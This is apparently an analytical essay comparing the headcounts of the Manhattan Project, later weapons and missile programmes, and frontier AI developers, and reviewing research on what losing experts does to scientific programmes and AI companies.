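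Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project up to August 1945, nearly four times its peak workforce. He assumed that the project replaced about 17% of its workers every month, which roughly reproduces the known number of hires. A reader objected that heavy departures after the war would have raised the average, so the wartime rate was probably lower. Wellerstein replied that the rates varied a great deal and that he had picked a smooth average that fitted the total. The estimate also counts each hire as a different person, although some people may have been hired twice. It is still good enough to show that far more people worked on the project over the whole war than at its peak.

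This difference matters less for AI companies at present. Most of Anthropic's staff joined recently, so unless many people have also left, the number who have ever worked there can't be far above its current headcount. The difference would matter more for a developer that had been through several rounds of departures.

Wellerstein has also seen estimates of about 600,000 people for the Soviet bomb project. That is close to his cumulative figure for the American project, both in number and as a share of the population. He doesn't say how the Soviet estimates were made, so they are weaker evidence than the American personnel records.

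Another reader argued that a fair count should go beyond the payroll to include the firms that supplied equipment, food and housing, and suggested that this might bring the total to 10% of the American workforce. That figure looks like a guess, and it is far above the roughly 1% that Wellerstein calculates for people the project hired. But the reader's point about suppliers is reasonable, and it also applies to AI developers, which buy most of their hardware from other companies.

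### Los Alamos

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, was the Manhattan Project's central laboratory. Its population is better documented than its staff. Truslow (1973), in *Manhattan District History*, an official account of the non-scientific side of the site, gives 5,675 people at the end of 1944 and estimates of 8,200 in 1945 and 10,000 in 1946. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* gives 6,000 for 1945, against about 75,000 at Oak Ridge and 15,000 at Richland, the town that served Hanford. The two 1945 figures for Los Alamos may refer to different months, because the town was growing quickly. Nobody took an official census until April 1946 because the size of the population was secret.

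These totals include children, spouses and shop workers, so the laboratory's own staff must have been a good deal smaller. Wellerstein's graph shows a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos and its related sites. But the graph covers contractors' employees, and many of the laboratory's technical workers were soldiers. The Army formed a special unit in October 1943 to keep laboratory employees who had been drafted and to fill technical posts for which it couldn't find civilians. Most of its members were engineers or had a similar background, and the unit had 1,823 men by October 1945.

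The laboratory had just under 4,000 people if the graph leaves out all of these soldiers, and nearer 2,000 if it includes them. Mackenzie and Spinardi say in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, that Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, which better fits the upper half of that range.

A support staff of similar size kept the place running. By March 1945 there were about 1,700 civil-service employees, and separate Army units supplied military police (with an authorised strength of 495) and staff for the power plant, garages and mess halls (465 at most). Together they came to about 2,650 people, not counting the construction firms' workers. Subtracting these workers from the town's population wouldn't give the number of scientists, because some of them commuted from as far as 50 miles away. The Army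 also provided free buses for about 60 Native American women who worked as maids for residents, because it considered saving the scientists' time essential.

Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's first director, thought that 50 scientists and 50 technicians could do the work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, tripled the number to 300. The laboratory ended up with seven to thirteen times that many people.

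Mackenzie and Spinardi attribute this to the physicists' expectation that producing the material would be difficult and the design fairly easy. The physicist Eugene Wigner even advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because the task there would be too simple. The work turned out to involve many engineering jobs that the physicists had underestimated. A naval officer who worked at one of the outlying sites recalled, in an appendix to Truslow's history, that the first buildings there were completely inadequate and that construction of new ones continued until just before the first test.

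This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about insiders' guesses that a couple of hundred people can train a frontier model, because experts tend to picture the part of the work they do themselves. But the parallel isn't exact, because Oppenheimer was forecasting the staff for something nobody had done, while the AI executives were describing work their industry was already doing.

### The people who did the design

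The design group inside wartime Los Alamos is harder to count because theory, experiment and engineering overlapped so much. The British mission suggests that headcount is also a poor measure of contribution. About two dozen scientists came to Los Alamos from Britain, perhaps 1% of the laboratory's staff. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, later called their collaboration absolutely essential to his division's work. Groves thought the British contribution was "helpful but not vital", and that the United States would have succeeded without it. They could both be right, since Bethe was judging one division and Groves the entire project.

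After the war the laboratory shrank, then took up the much harder problem of the hydrogen bomb. In *Igniting The Light Elements*, a doctoral history of that work from 1942 to 1952, Fitzpatrick (1998) concludes that a small number of Los Alamos staff and affiliates were responsible for its theoretical side. She also describes a project that needed far more than theorists. Calculations had to wait for better computers, materials were scarce, and work on ordinary atomic bombs competed with the new project. Theorists also had to deal with engineering questions themselves. The number of theorists was only one of several things that could delay the project, and it is hard to tell from headcount alone which mattered most.

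The best figure for designers at the end of the Cold War comes from Mackenzie and Spinardi, who interviewed weapons designers at Los Alamos and at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. They reported in the mid-1990s that the pool of fully experienced designers in the United States was "no greater than a few dozen" and shrinking. Each laboratory had several thousand employees, so these designers were well under 1% of the staff.

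But "fully experienced" is a demanding standard. The United States had been designing nuclear weapons for half a century by then, and a designer might need many years and several tests to qualify. Many more people must have worked on design without meeting that standard. So this is a count of the most experienced members of a design group, and it isn't comparable to a count of everyone who trains AI models for a living.

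### Smaller national programmes

Later programmes were much smaller than the Manhattan Project, and South Africa's is the best documented of the very small ones. Accounts published after the country gave up its weapons put the staff of its weapons organisation at about 100 in the early 1980s, of whom about 40 worked directly on the weapons. By the end of the decade it had about 300 staff, roughly half of them on weapons work. These figures leave out the separate and larger effort to produce the fissile material, so they show how small the final stage of a programme can be, but not how few people a country needs for the whole programme.

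By most accounts, Iraq's programme before 1991 and Pakistan's each employed several thousand people. The published totals are rough and tend to combine scientists, technicians and plant workers, so it is hard to tell from them how large the design groups were.

All of these countries also relied on foreign training that doesn't appear in their staff totals. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) found that the scientists in successful programmes almost always came from the country itself, but a significant number of the first generation had trained abroad, often in civilian nuclear laboratories, and then returned. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Counting only a programme's own employees makes the task look smaller than it was, because a much larger foreign organisation had already developed some of their skills.

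### The Nth Country Experiment

The smallest design group on record was part of an American experiment in the 1960s. Officials were worried about which country would be next to build a bomb, and called it the "Nth country". Livermore tested whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified publications alone. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified government records, has released what the American government is willing to disclose about the experiment, but most of the technical content remains secret.

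Livermore began the experiment in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. A third joined in March 1965, and one of the original two left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. The experiment was planned to last a year but took about three. The group submitted its final draft report in December 1966 and presented its design for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Afterwards a weapons designer told the physicists that their device would have worked.

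The total effort was "three man years", according to the laboratory's summary. Two people working full-time from the spring of 1964 to the end of 1966 would have put in more than five years between them, so the physicists spent perhaps half their time on it. On paper, then, a design group could be as small as two or three people working part-time.

The figure of three needs some qualification, because the physicists were not typical. They were ignorant of weapons, but the National Security Archive records that they were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), a Nautilus magazine article, calls them a "ragtag group" whom the laboratory picked for their ignorance of the subject. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the weapons scientist who oversaw the experiment suggested not,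 pointing out that the laboratory was strict in hiring physicists and even stricter in choosing postdoctoral researchers.

The physicists could also use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical support. If they wanted to know the result of a test, they described it in writing, and experienced bomb designers whom they never met calculated the outcome and sent it back. The laboratory allowed only written messages because it worried that "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might give something away. This kept the experts from steering the design, but they still did the work of an experimental department. In a real programme, other people would have had to build the equipment and run the tests.

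Unlike the wartime scientists, the physicists knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research on the relevant physics. So the experiment measured the effort needed to repeat something, which is usually much less than the effort needed to do it first.

Then there was everything that the experiment left out:

- The physicists produced no nuclear material. An appendix to the summary assumed that a country would need its own production plants, whose running costs would include the salaries of several hundred people.
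- They manufactured nothing. The summary simply assumed that the country had laboratories and a weapon production complex.
- They carried out no nuclear test. The physicists thought that their design was credible without one, but they could see no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

Two reviewers at the time also objected that the physicists had chosen the more scientifically interesting approach, while a government might have cared more about quick results. This suggests the three years may overstate how long a design on paper would take, but it doesn't affect the number of people needed for the rest of the programme.

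Nautilus concludes that access to material, not know-how, was the limiting factor. The experiment supports this for the know-how needed to complete a design on paper. It provides no evidence about manufacturing skills, because nobody tried to make anything.

### Missile teams

Missile programmes were staffed similarly, although the available numbers are rounder and less certain than those from the Manhattan Project's personnel records. Germany developed the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Histories usually say that up to 12,000 people worked there at its height, a figure that includes far more people than the engineers who designed the missile.

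Production involved even more people, and much of the labour was forced. The SS made concentration-camp prisoners build V-2s in tunnels near the town of Nordhausen. About 60,000 prisoners passed through the Mittelbau-Dora camps there, and about 20,000 of them died. Not all of them worked on the missile; many dug tunnels or worked on other weapons. But a V-2 staff total that covers only Peenemünde leaves out the prisoners who did the worst work.

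After the war, the United States brought over about 120 members of the Peenemünde rocket team as part of Operation Paperclip, which recruited more than 1,600 German specialists in many fields. The Soviet Union moved more than 2,000 specialists from Germany in a single operation in October 1946. Most of them worked in industries other than missiles, such as aircraft, and only about 150 went to the main Soviet missile institute.

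The 120 and 150 were the people each government took because it could reach them and thought them useful, so neither number is the size of a missile design group. The group in America worked alongside the Army and its contractors. In the Soviet Union, the Germans worked largely apart from the Soviet designers, who had their own organisation and developed their own missiles.

The Army's rocket development team at Huntsville, Alabama, had grown to about 4,700 people by the time it transferred to the new space agency, NASA, in 1960. Roughly 100 of them, or about 2%, were members of the original German group. The Germans held many of the senior posts, but the Americans who had joined them did most of the work. The 4,700 excludes people at the companies that built large parts of the rockets.

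### The numbers side by side

The table compares these programmes with frontier AI. The Anthropic figures are calculated by applying the technical and training shares from the earlier core-group estimate to the company's 5,300 employees. This gives about 1,600 to 2,650 technical staff and a core group of about 160 to 1,060, with a middle value of about 420.

| Programme | Whole programme | Central laboratory | Design or core group |
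|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at the June 1944 peak; about 485,000 by August 1945 | Los Alamos: about 2,000 to 4,000 | No separate count |
| American weapons design, mid-1990s | No figure here | Two laboratories with several thousand staff each | A few dozen "fully experienced" designers |
| South Africa, 1980s | Larger; includes material production | About 100, later about 300 | About 40, later about 150, on weapons work |
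| Nth Country Experiment, 1964 to 1967 | Several hundred for the material plants, on paper only | Assumed, not staffed | Three, part-time |
| German V-2 | Includes many of the 60,000 Mittelbau-Dora prisoners | Peenemünde: up to 12,000 | No separate count |
| American Army rocket team, 1960 | Larger; includes contractors | About 4,700 | About 100 from the original German group |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 5,300 employees, suppliers excluded | About 1,600 to 2,650 technical staff | About 160 to 1,060 |
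| All frontier AI developers, 2026 | No total | Several separate companies | About 2,000 (420 to 8,500) |

The clearest match is at the middle level, where Anthropic's technical staff is roughly the size of wartime Los Alamos or a little smaller. With the middle values used earlier, all the frontier developers together have about 10,000 technical staff, or two and a half to five times as many as Los Alamos had. In that sense, the world now has several laboratories the size of Los Alamos working on similar problems.

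The numbers in the last column are harder to compare because each is based on a different test. The American figure for the 1990s counts only fully experienced designers, the South African figure covers everyone on weapons work, and the AI figure covers people whose main job is training models, including many newcomers. A looser test would raise the American number, and a stricter one would lower the AI figure of 420. The 38 people who watched over GPT-4's training runs are also "a few dozen", but OpenAI didn't choose the names by experience.

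AI companies also seem to have an unusually high proportion of technical staff, probably 30 to 50% of employees at Anthropic. Los Alamos had between 1.6% and 3.2% of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. (The Los Alamos percentages are approximate because the project as a whole peaked a year before the laboratory did.) Nearly all of this difference arises because the Manhattan Project built its own factories and employed the people who ran them, through its contractors. AI developers use chips that other companies design and make, and often rent them in data centres they don't own. A comparable figure for AI would include the staff of these suppliers, power companies and data-labelling firms, but nobody has published one.

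### What carries over to AI and what doesn't

The comparison is fair in one important way, because in both the weapons and missile programmes and frontier AI developers, a small group of experts works inside a much larger organisation and depends on it. The theorists at Los Alamos needed computing power that they didn't yet have, and AI researchers often complain of the same shortage. The American wartime project also relied heavily on refugees and visitors from abroad, so its staffing looks more like that of today's American AI companies than like the mostly home-grown programmes that Carrigan describes.

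Differences in secrecy weaken the comparison between nuclear weapons teams and AI teams. Los Alamos staff could not receive visitors or publish their work, and they needed permission to go on holiday. They were unlikely to leave for a rival bomb laboratory. AI researchers, by contrast, change employers often, and many of their methods eventually become public. The number of people who have trained a large model and could return to it is therefore probably larger, relative to the present core group, than the equivalent number was for nuclear weapons design. The historical staff figures do not help to estimate how much larger.

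The Army decided how many people Los Alamos would have and could assign soldiers to fill the gaps. Frontier AI developers compete for the same researchers and repeat much of each other's work, so the worldwide core group of about 2,000 is several teams doing similar things. A single developer's core group, a few hundred people, is therefore a fairer comparison for the design group of one government programme. Frontier AI also has no single employer whose records would give the total, as the Army's do for the Manhattan Project.

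Most American bomb design work took place at Los Alamos, a single isolated site, though the wider project was spread across the country. Frontier AI work has several hubs under different governments, so a count for any one place would miss much of the field.

The largest difference between building nuclear weapons and building AI models is probably the need for physical material. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers were employed to produce fissile material, which the country could not buy, and every additional bomb needed more of it. Chips are scarce and expensive, but a company with enough money can rent them without employing the people who made them. Once a model exists, anyone who has the files can copy it in minutes.

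But this doesn't mean that a tiny group could build a frontier model the way three physicists designed a bomb on paper. Nuclear design and manufacture were separate jobs, so the Nth Country Experiment could test a design on the assumption that someone else would manufacture it. In AI, the training run both tests most of a design and produces the model. However good its written plan, a small group couldn't learn whether the plan worked until it had tens of thousands of chips and the engineers to keep them running.

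## What past losses of experts did to research programmes

To learn how losing experts affects research, economists have studied events that removed scientists for reasons unrelated to how the research was going, such as political dismissals and early deaths. Ordinary departures are a poor guide because people often leave laboratories that are already in trouble. After a dismissal or death, close collaborators usually do worse for years, while the wider field may recover or even gain, so the results depend heavily on whose output a study measures.

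### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. About a decade later, Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses the two events to compare how losing scientists and losing buildings affected departments. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their research. Those that lost none therefore show roughly what would have happened to the others without the dismissals.

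Losing 10% of its scientists to dismissals cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. If output follows a bell curve, that would move a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. Losing 10% of its buildings to bombing cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, which would move it to about the 48th. The bombed departments recovered, but the effect of the dismissals persisted in the long run.

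In an earlier paper on the same dismissals, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no sign that the scientists who kept their posts published less after losing colleagues in their own department. This suggests that the departments declined mainly because they lost the dismissed scientists' own work and failed to hire equally good successors. Such successors were hard to hire because the government interfered in appointments and had driven many of the best candidates abroad.

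Many of those who went abroad kept working. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared American patenting in the émigrés' fields of chemistry with patenting in the fields of other German chemists, and found that it rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Part of what the German departments lost therefore appeared in another country's output, which a study of German universities alone would miss.

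The small effect of the bombing may not hold for research that needs expensive machines. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) summarises a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment produced substantially less, and their output stayed lower. Frontier AI depends on chips, so it is closer to this kind of research than to the mathematics of the 1930s. There is little reason to expect Waldinger's four-to-one ratio between people and buildings to apply to it.

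His departments also had a roughly fixed number of posts and filled them slowly, whereas a fast-growing developer such as Anthropic recruits and trains newcomers all the time. That could make it better at replacing people, or it could mean that the few with long experience matter more. Evidence from German universities can't show which.

### What close collaborators lose

Economists can use early deaths to study the loss of individuals instead of departments. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (*Superstar Extinction*, 2008) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent academic life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% on average and stayed lower. The losses spread mainly among people who worked on similar problems, and sharing a workplace mattered less. This fits Waldinger's finding that departmental colleagues were hardly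 affected, because people in one department often work on unrelated problems.

Losing a scientist or engineer can set back colleagues even if that person wasn't famous. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2017) linked American tax records to patents from 1996 to 2012 to study inventors whose co-inventors died early. Its 2015 draft counts 4,714 such deaths. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors' earnings were down by 4% and their patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15%.

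Both figures come from a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that had no such loss:

effect = (after − before, for co-inventors of someone who died) − (after − before, for co-inventors of a similar person who lived)

Suppose a group that lost experts goes from 10 patents a year to 11, while a comparable group that didn't goes from 10 to 13. The first group has grown, but the estimated effect of the loss is 2 fewer patents a year, or about 15% of the 13 it would otherwise have reached. Similarly, an AI company can release better models every year after losing researchers and still be worse off than if they had stayed.

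Jaravel and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of close-knit teams, whose members had built up an ability to work together that they could not easily rebuild with someone new. They ruled out disruption to the firm, lost contacts and the loss of guidance from above as the main causes. The typical inventor in their data works with a few people for years. A training run involves many more people, some of whom can cover for each other, so the 15% figure probably overstates what the average member of a large team would lose.

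If experts' value comes from working together, moving the whole team should preserve much of it. Baghai, Silva and Ye tested this in *Teams and Bankruptcy* by studying American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who depended on teamwork produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards. But former collaborators often moved to a new firm together, and those who did became more productive. This is probably the closest of these studies to the AI industry, where companies sometimes hire several members of a rival's team at once. Because the original employers had failed, it doesn't show how a healthy company fares after losing a team.

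### What happens to the field

Losing a leading expert can benefit a field while harming that expert's collaborators. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early with similar subfields that had no such death. The dead scientists' collaborators published far fewer articles. Articles by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average. An unusually large share of the additional articles became highly cited, and many were by researchers new to the subfield. The economists suggest that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person is alive.

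The net effect on a subfield depends on how much of its work the collaborators did. Suppose they wrote 20 of its 100 articles a year. An 8.6% rise in the other 80 would add about 7 articles, enough to offset a fall of about a third in the collaborators' output. If the collaborators had written half of the articles, the same rise would offset a fall of only 8.6%.

Newcomers can fill a gap only if they can enter the field. A biologist entering a new subfield needs a grant and access to a laboratory, whereas someone who wants to train a frontier model needs a quantity of chips that very few employers have. But several AI developers already do much the same work, so the people who fill a gap at one developer may already be working at another. The life-science result makes it more plausible that AI research as a whole would absorb the loss of any particular person, but it is much weaker evidence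 about how a single company would fare.

In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran studied a field that gained experts. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1991, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to a 2012 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with the Soviets' work became less productive. They were also more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and they wrote fewer of the papers the economists call "home runs".

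Borjas and Doran found that the émigrés' work made up for the fall in American mathematicians' output, but found no evidence that it raised the total by much. This is probably because university posts and space in leading journals grew slowly, so newcomers partly displaced people who were already there. The study doesn't measure what mathematics in the former Soviet Union lost.

AI developers are hiring quickly, so a researcher who arrives from abroad is less likely to push someone else out. But computing power may limit AI research as the number of professorships limited mathematics. If a company can run only a few large experiments at a time, an additional expert adds less than they would with unlimited chips, and the company loses less when an expert leaves.

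### Whether a skill can die out

All of these cases involve fields that carried on. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked what would happen if the work stopped altogether. Their article of 1995, which MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprinted the following year, challenged the common view that nobody can "uninvent" nuclear weapons. The argument has four steps:

1. Designing nuclear weapons requires tacit knowledge as well as the explicit kind found in textbooks and files.
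2. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person through shared work, and skills decay if nobody practises them.
3. If design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the last people with the skills would die without successors.
4. A country that wanted the weapons again would then have to reinvent them, which need not be easier than inventing them was.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which MacKenzie and Spinardi supported with three kinds of evidence. The first was the history of Los Alamos. By the spring of 1943 its physicists already had the basic idea of the bomb and were fairly confident about the science, but explicit knowledge of physics was not enough, and they ended up needing a far larger staff than they had expected.

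They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, without seeking or receiving secret information. The designers said their work relied on judgement acquired through experience, above all by comparing their predictions with test results, and insisted that computer simulations had not replaced it. They may have been right, but like the AI executives quoted earlier, they had an interest in making their skills sound rare.

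The remaining evidence came from the spread of the weapons to other countries. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out that the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design and set out to copy it, but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. These delays suggest that tacit knowledge mattered, but they could have had other causes. The Soviet Union, for example, was also building an entire nuclear industry in a country devastated by war.

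The two sociologists conceded that later programmes know roughly how hard the task is, because others have already done it. They also acknowledged that relevant skills can survive outside weapons work, in civilian nuclear power or ordinary military technology, and that they couldn't rule out simpler routes to a crude weapon. The Nth Country Experiment raises further doubts about their argument, at least for design on paper.

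The second concession matters most for AI. Civilian work would preserve only some weapons skills, but almost all the skills used to train a frontier model have uses elsewhere. Engineers who have never worked on a frontier model train smaller models, run large clusters of chips and publish methods. It is hard to imagine all of that work stopping for two generations.

### Replies from the laboratories and an intelligence journal

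The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, which made its laboratories a partial test of the argument. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, gives the view of an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos and found plenty of the worry that MacKenzie and Spinardi had described. Engineers joked that they were "dinosaurs", and one asked her how to save a dying culture.

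But nearly fifteen years after the last test, she judged the American weapons programmes "remarkably healthy", even though many of the most experienced designers and engineers had left. The government was spending several billion dollars a year on simulation and experiments. Several thousand experts were still at work, and each year the laboratories certified that the country's seven types of weapon remained reliable. She argued that MacKenzie and Spinardi had given too little attention to the community of people who hold the knowledge. In her view, people who share an identity and a sense of purpose find new ways to train their successors and to satisfy themselves that the weapons work.

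This is good evidence against the view that a programme falls apart when its senior people retire. It is weaker evidence against the original argument, which was about a complete stop lasting perhaps two generations, because the laboratories never stopped working. And without tests, a lack of open challenges shows that people trust the weapons, but not necessarily that the designers' skills have survived.

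Gusterson (2005), another anthropologist, describes how the laboratories taught new designers without new tests. Staff used modern physics to reinterpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets for decades, and rewrote old two-dimensional simulations for much more powerful computers. A laboratory can use this method to turn some of its veterans' experience into exercises for newcomers, but only if someone has kept the records, including those of failed tests.

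Manufacturing skills seem to have declined more than design skills. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?* reports that the agency in charge of the American nuclear stockpile is trying to rebuild capabilities that largely disappeared after the Cold War. Laboratory leaders hope that digital production methods and AI will make the work faster and cheaper than it used to be. Some abilities therefore faded within about a generation, though the United States still had enough money and expertise to try to restore them.

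In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 review in the Central Intelligence Agency's journal, Dennis largely accepts that tacit knowledge matters. The review expresses his views, not the agency's. He reports that an American laboratory needs roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer. In the 1950s, the newly founded Livermore laboratory's first two tests failed even though it had access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge.

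But Livermore soon became a successful weapons laboratory. Dennis concludes from such cases that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but that the lack of it probably won't stop a determined country. Carrigan gives an example from Iran, where engineers lost a number of centrifuges to a problem that no manual covered. They found the cause themselves, which probably took a few weeks' work.

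Dennis also points out that what counts as tacit knowledge changes. When biologists first began copying DNA with a technique called PCR, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the skill into machines, and now almost anyone with a little training can do PCR. Something similar happens when an AI developer turns a researcher's habits into monitoring software. But PCR is a stable technique, while frontier AI methods keep changing, so new unwritten skills appear as others become routine.

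Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, has since taken up the uninvention argument from the perspective of disarmament. He treats a weapons programme as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. Making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling the whole system, and the erosion of tacit knowledge is only one part of that. On this view, losing its experts would not by itself end a programme that kept its institutions and funding and could train successors.

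The end of the Soviet Union offers some support for that. The United States and its allies feared that unemployed weapons scientists would take their skills to states that wanted a bomb. Carrigan notes that there was no mass exodus to those states, although many scientists emigrated to the West and Western schemes to find civilian work for the others made slow progress. Russia kept its weapons laboratories and remained a nuclear power.

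### The Iranian nuclear programme

Attacks killed at least four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012 and another in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel, which generally declined to comment. In June 2025, during its war with Iran, Israel said that it had killed nuclear scientists, and its ambassador to France put the number at 14 or more. After the 2020 killing, a United Nations expert on unlawful executions said that such targeted killings outside armed conflict violate international human rights law.

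Officials and analysts disagree about whether these deaths delayed the programme. The ambassador told the Associated Press that the 2025 deaths had set it back by years. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American non-proliferation official, said in the same report that the blueprints would remain and that a new generation of doctoral students would work out the rest. Britain's foreign secretary told Parliament that strikes could not destroy knowledge Iran had built up over decades. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, took a similar view.

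Estimates of the total damage from the 2025 war also varied. According to press reports, an early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. The head of the IAEA thought that Iran could resume some uranium enrichment within months. These estimates mostly reflect the bombing of enrichment plants, so nobody can tell from them how much delay the loss of experts caused.

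The earlier record doesn't show an obvious slowdown. Iran roughly doubled its number of installed centrifuges between 2010 and 2013. Days after the killing in November 2020, its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to a higher level, and Iran began enriching to that level in January 2021. The killings may have slowed enrichment, or the anger they caused may have sped it up. Sabotage, sanctions and negotiations also affected it during those years.

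The effect on weapons design is even harder to judge. American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had halted its organised weapons programme in 2003, and in March 2025 they still judged that it was not building a weapon. A suspended programme has no timetable against which to measure a delay. For the same reason, the case is of almost no use in judging how a commercial industry with many employers responds to losing staff.

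### AI developers that lost staff to rivals

AI companies often lose people to each other. SignalFire, an American investment firm that tracks careers through online profiles, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If departures were spread evenly over the two years, Anthropic lost about 11% of these recruits a year and Meta about 20%. By comparison, about 2.3% of the Chinese researchers in Carnegie's study left American institutions each year. The two groups differ, and online profiles are unreliable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that companies lose people far more often than the United States does.

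At the end of June 2025 Meta announced eleven recruits to a new AI group, seven of whom came from OpenAI. Others followed, and a few went back to OpenAI within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5 is weak evidence of how the departures affected the company, because most of the work on it must have preceded them. The later two releases show that OpenAI kept up a quick pace for at least half a year, but not whether the models would have been better or come out sooner if nobody had left.

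According to Business Insider, 11 of the 14 authors listed on Meta's first Llama paper, from 2023, had left the company by May 2025, several of them for the French developer Mistral. Meta still released Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4, and the Llama 3 team was so large that the original authors could have been only a small part of it. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and the press reported that Meta had postponed the largest version. The departures may have contributed, but Meta had also changed the model's design and scale, and the authors who left could have made the same mistakes if they had stayed.

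Apple's delay in releasing an improved version of its assistant, Siri, could easily be mistaken for a result of staff departures. The leader of its model-building team went to Meta in July 2025, and several colleagues also left, but Apple had already announced the delay in March. In January 2026 Apple and Google said that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini. Apple was never a frontier developer, so it could buy a better model than its own, which a company at the front of the field cannot do.

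Two younger companies, xAI and Thinking Machines, lost founders. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, although not all of them went to rivals. The company released Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 in 2025, while some of them were leaving, and has kept releasing models since. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff had founded less than a year earlier, lost several founding members in the same period, some of them back to OpenAI. It had released too little by then to tell whether its work slowed.

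In late 2020 and early 2021, a group of senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. OpenAI probably lost something, but it still launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. The departures also increased the number of organisations able to train a frontier model.

Release dates are a crude measure of these effects. Companies choose them for commercial reasons, can call a small improvement a new version, and can hold back a finished model to test its safety. A proper test would need a comparison group like Waldinger's untouched departments, and the AI industry hardly has one. There are only a few frontier developers, and when one loses researchers, the others have usually hired them. If Meta improves after recruiting from OpenAI, a comparison between the two would count Meta's gain as part of OpenAI's loss.

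## How far AI development now depends on particular people

AI developers also depend less on their staff if they can replace the people who leave. Other organisations may already have the same skills, the methods may be available in writing, or AI systems may be able to do the work.

### Organisations that have trained very large models

A common threshold for a very large training run is 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. As Epoch AI notes, the European Union's AI Act uses it to identify models that pose "systemic risks". By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 publicly known models that probably reached it, from 12 developers in four countries.

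| Headquarters | Developers (models) | Total models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Meta (2), xAI (2), Inflection (2), NVIDIA (1) | 26 |
| China | Zhipu (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 |
| France | Mistral (2) | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 |

The oldest model on the list is GPT-4, from March 2023, so the number of organisations rose from one to 12 in a little over two years. By the concentration index, the 33 models come from about 7.3 effective developers but only about 1.6 effective countries, whereas authors at NeurIPS 2025 come from about four effective countries. Poleg, in *Old/New*, charts Epoch's data up to August 2026 and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation behind frontier models. The chart omits models without a numerical estimate.

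The count of 12 is uncertain in both directions. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch infers the computation from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Raising the threshold to 2 × 10²⁵ would remove four developers (Inflection, NVIDIA, Huawei and Aramco) and leave eight. Epoch also lists 22 more models that may have reached 10²⁵. Alibaba has probably passed 10²⁵ since the count was made, with a September 2025 model that Epoch tentatively puts at 1.5 × 10²⁵.

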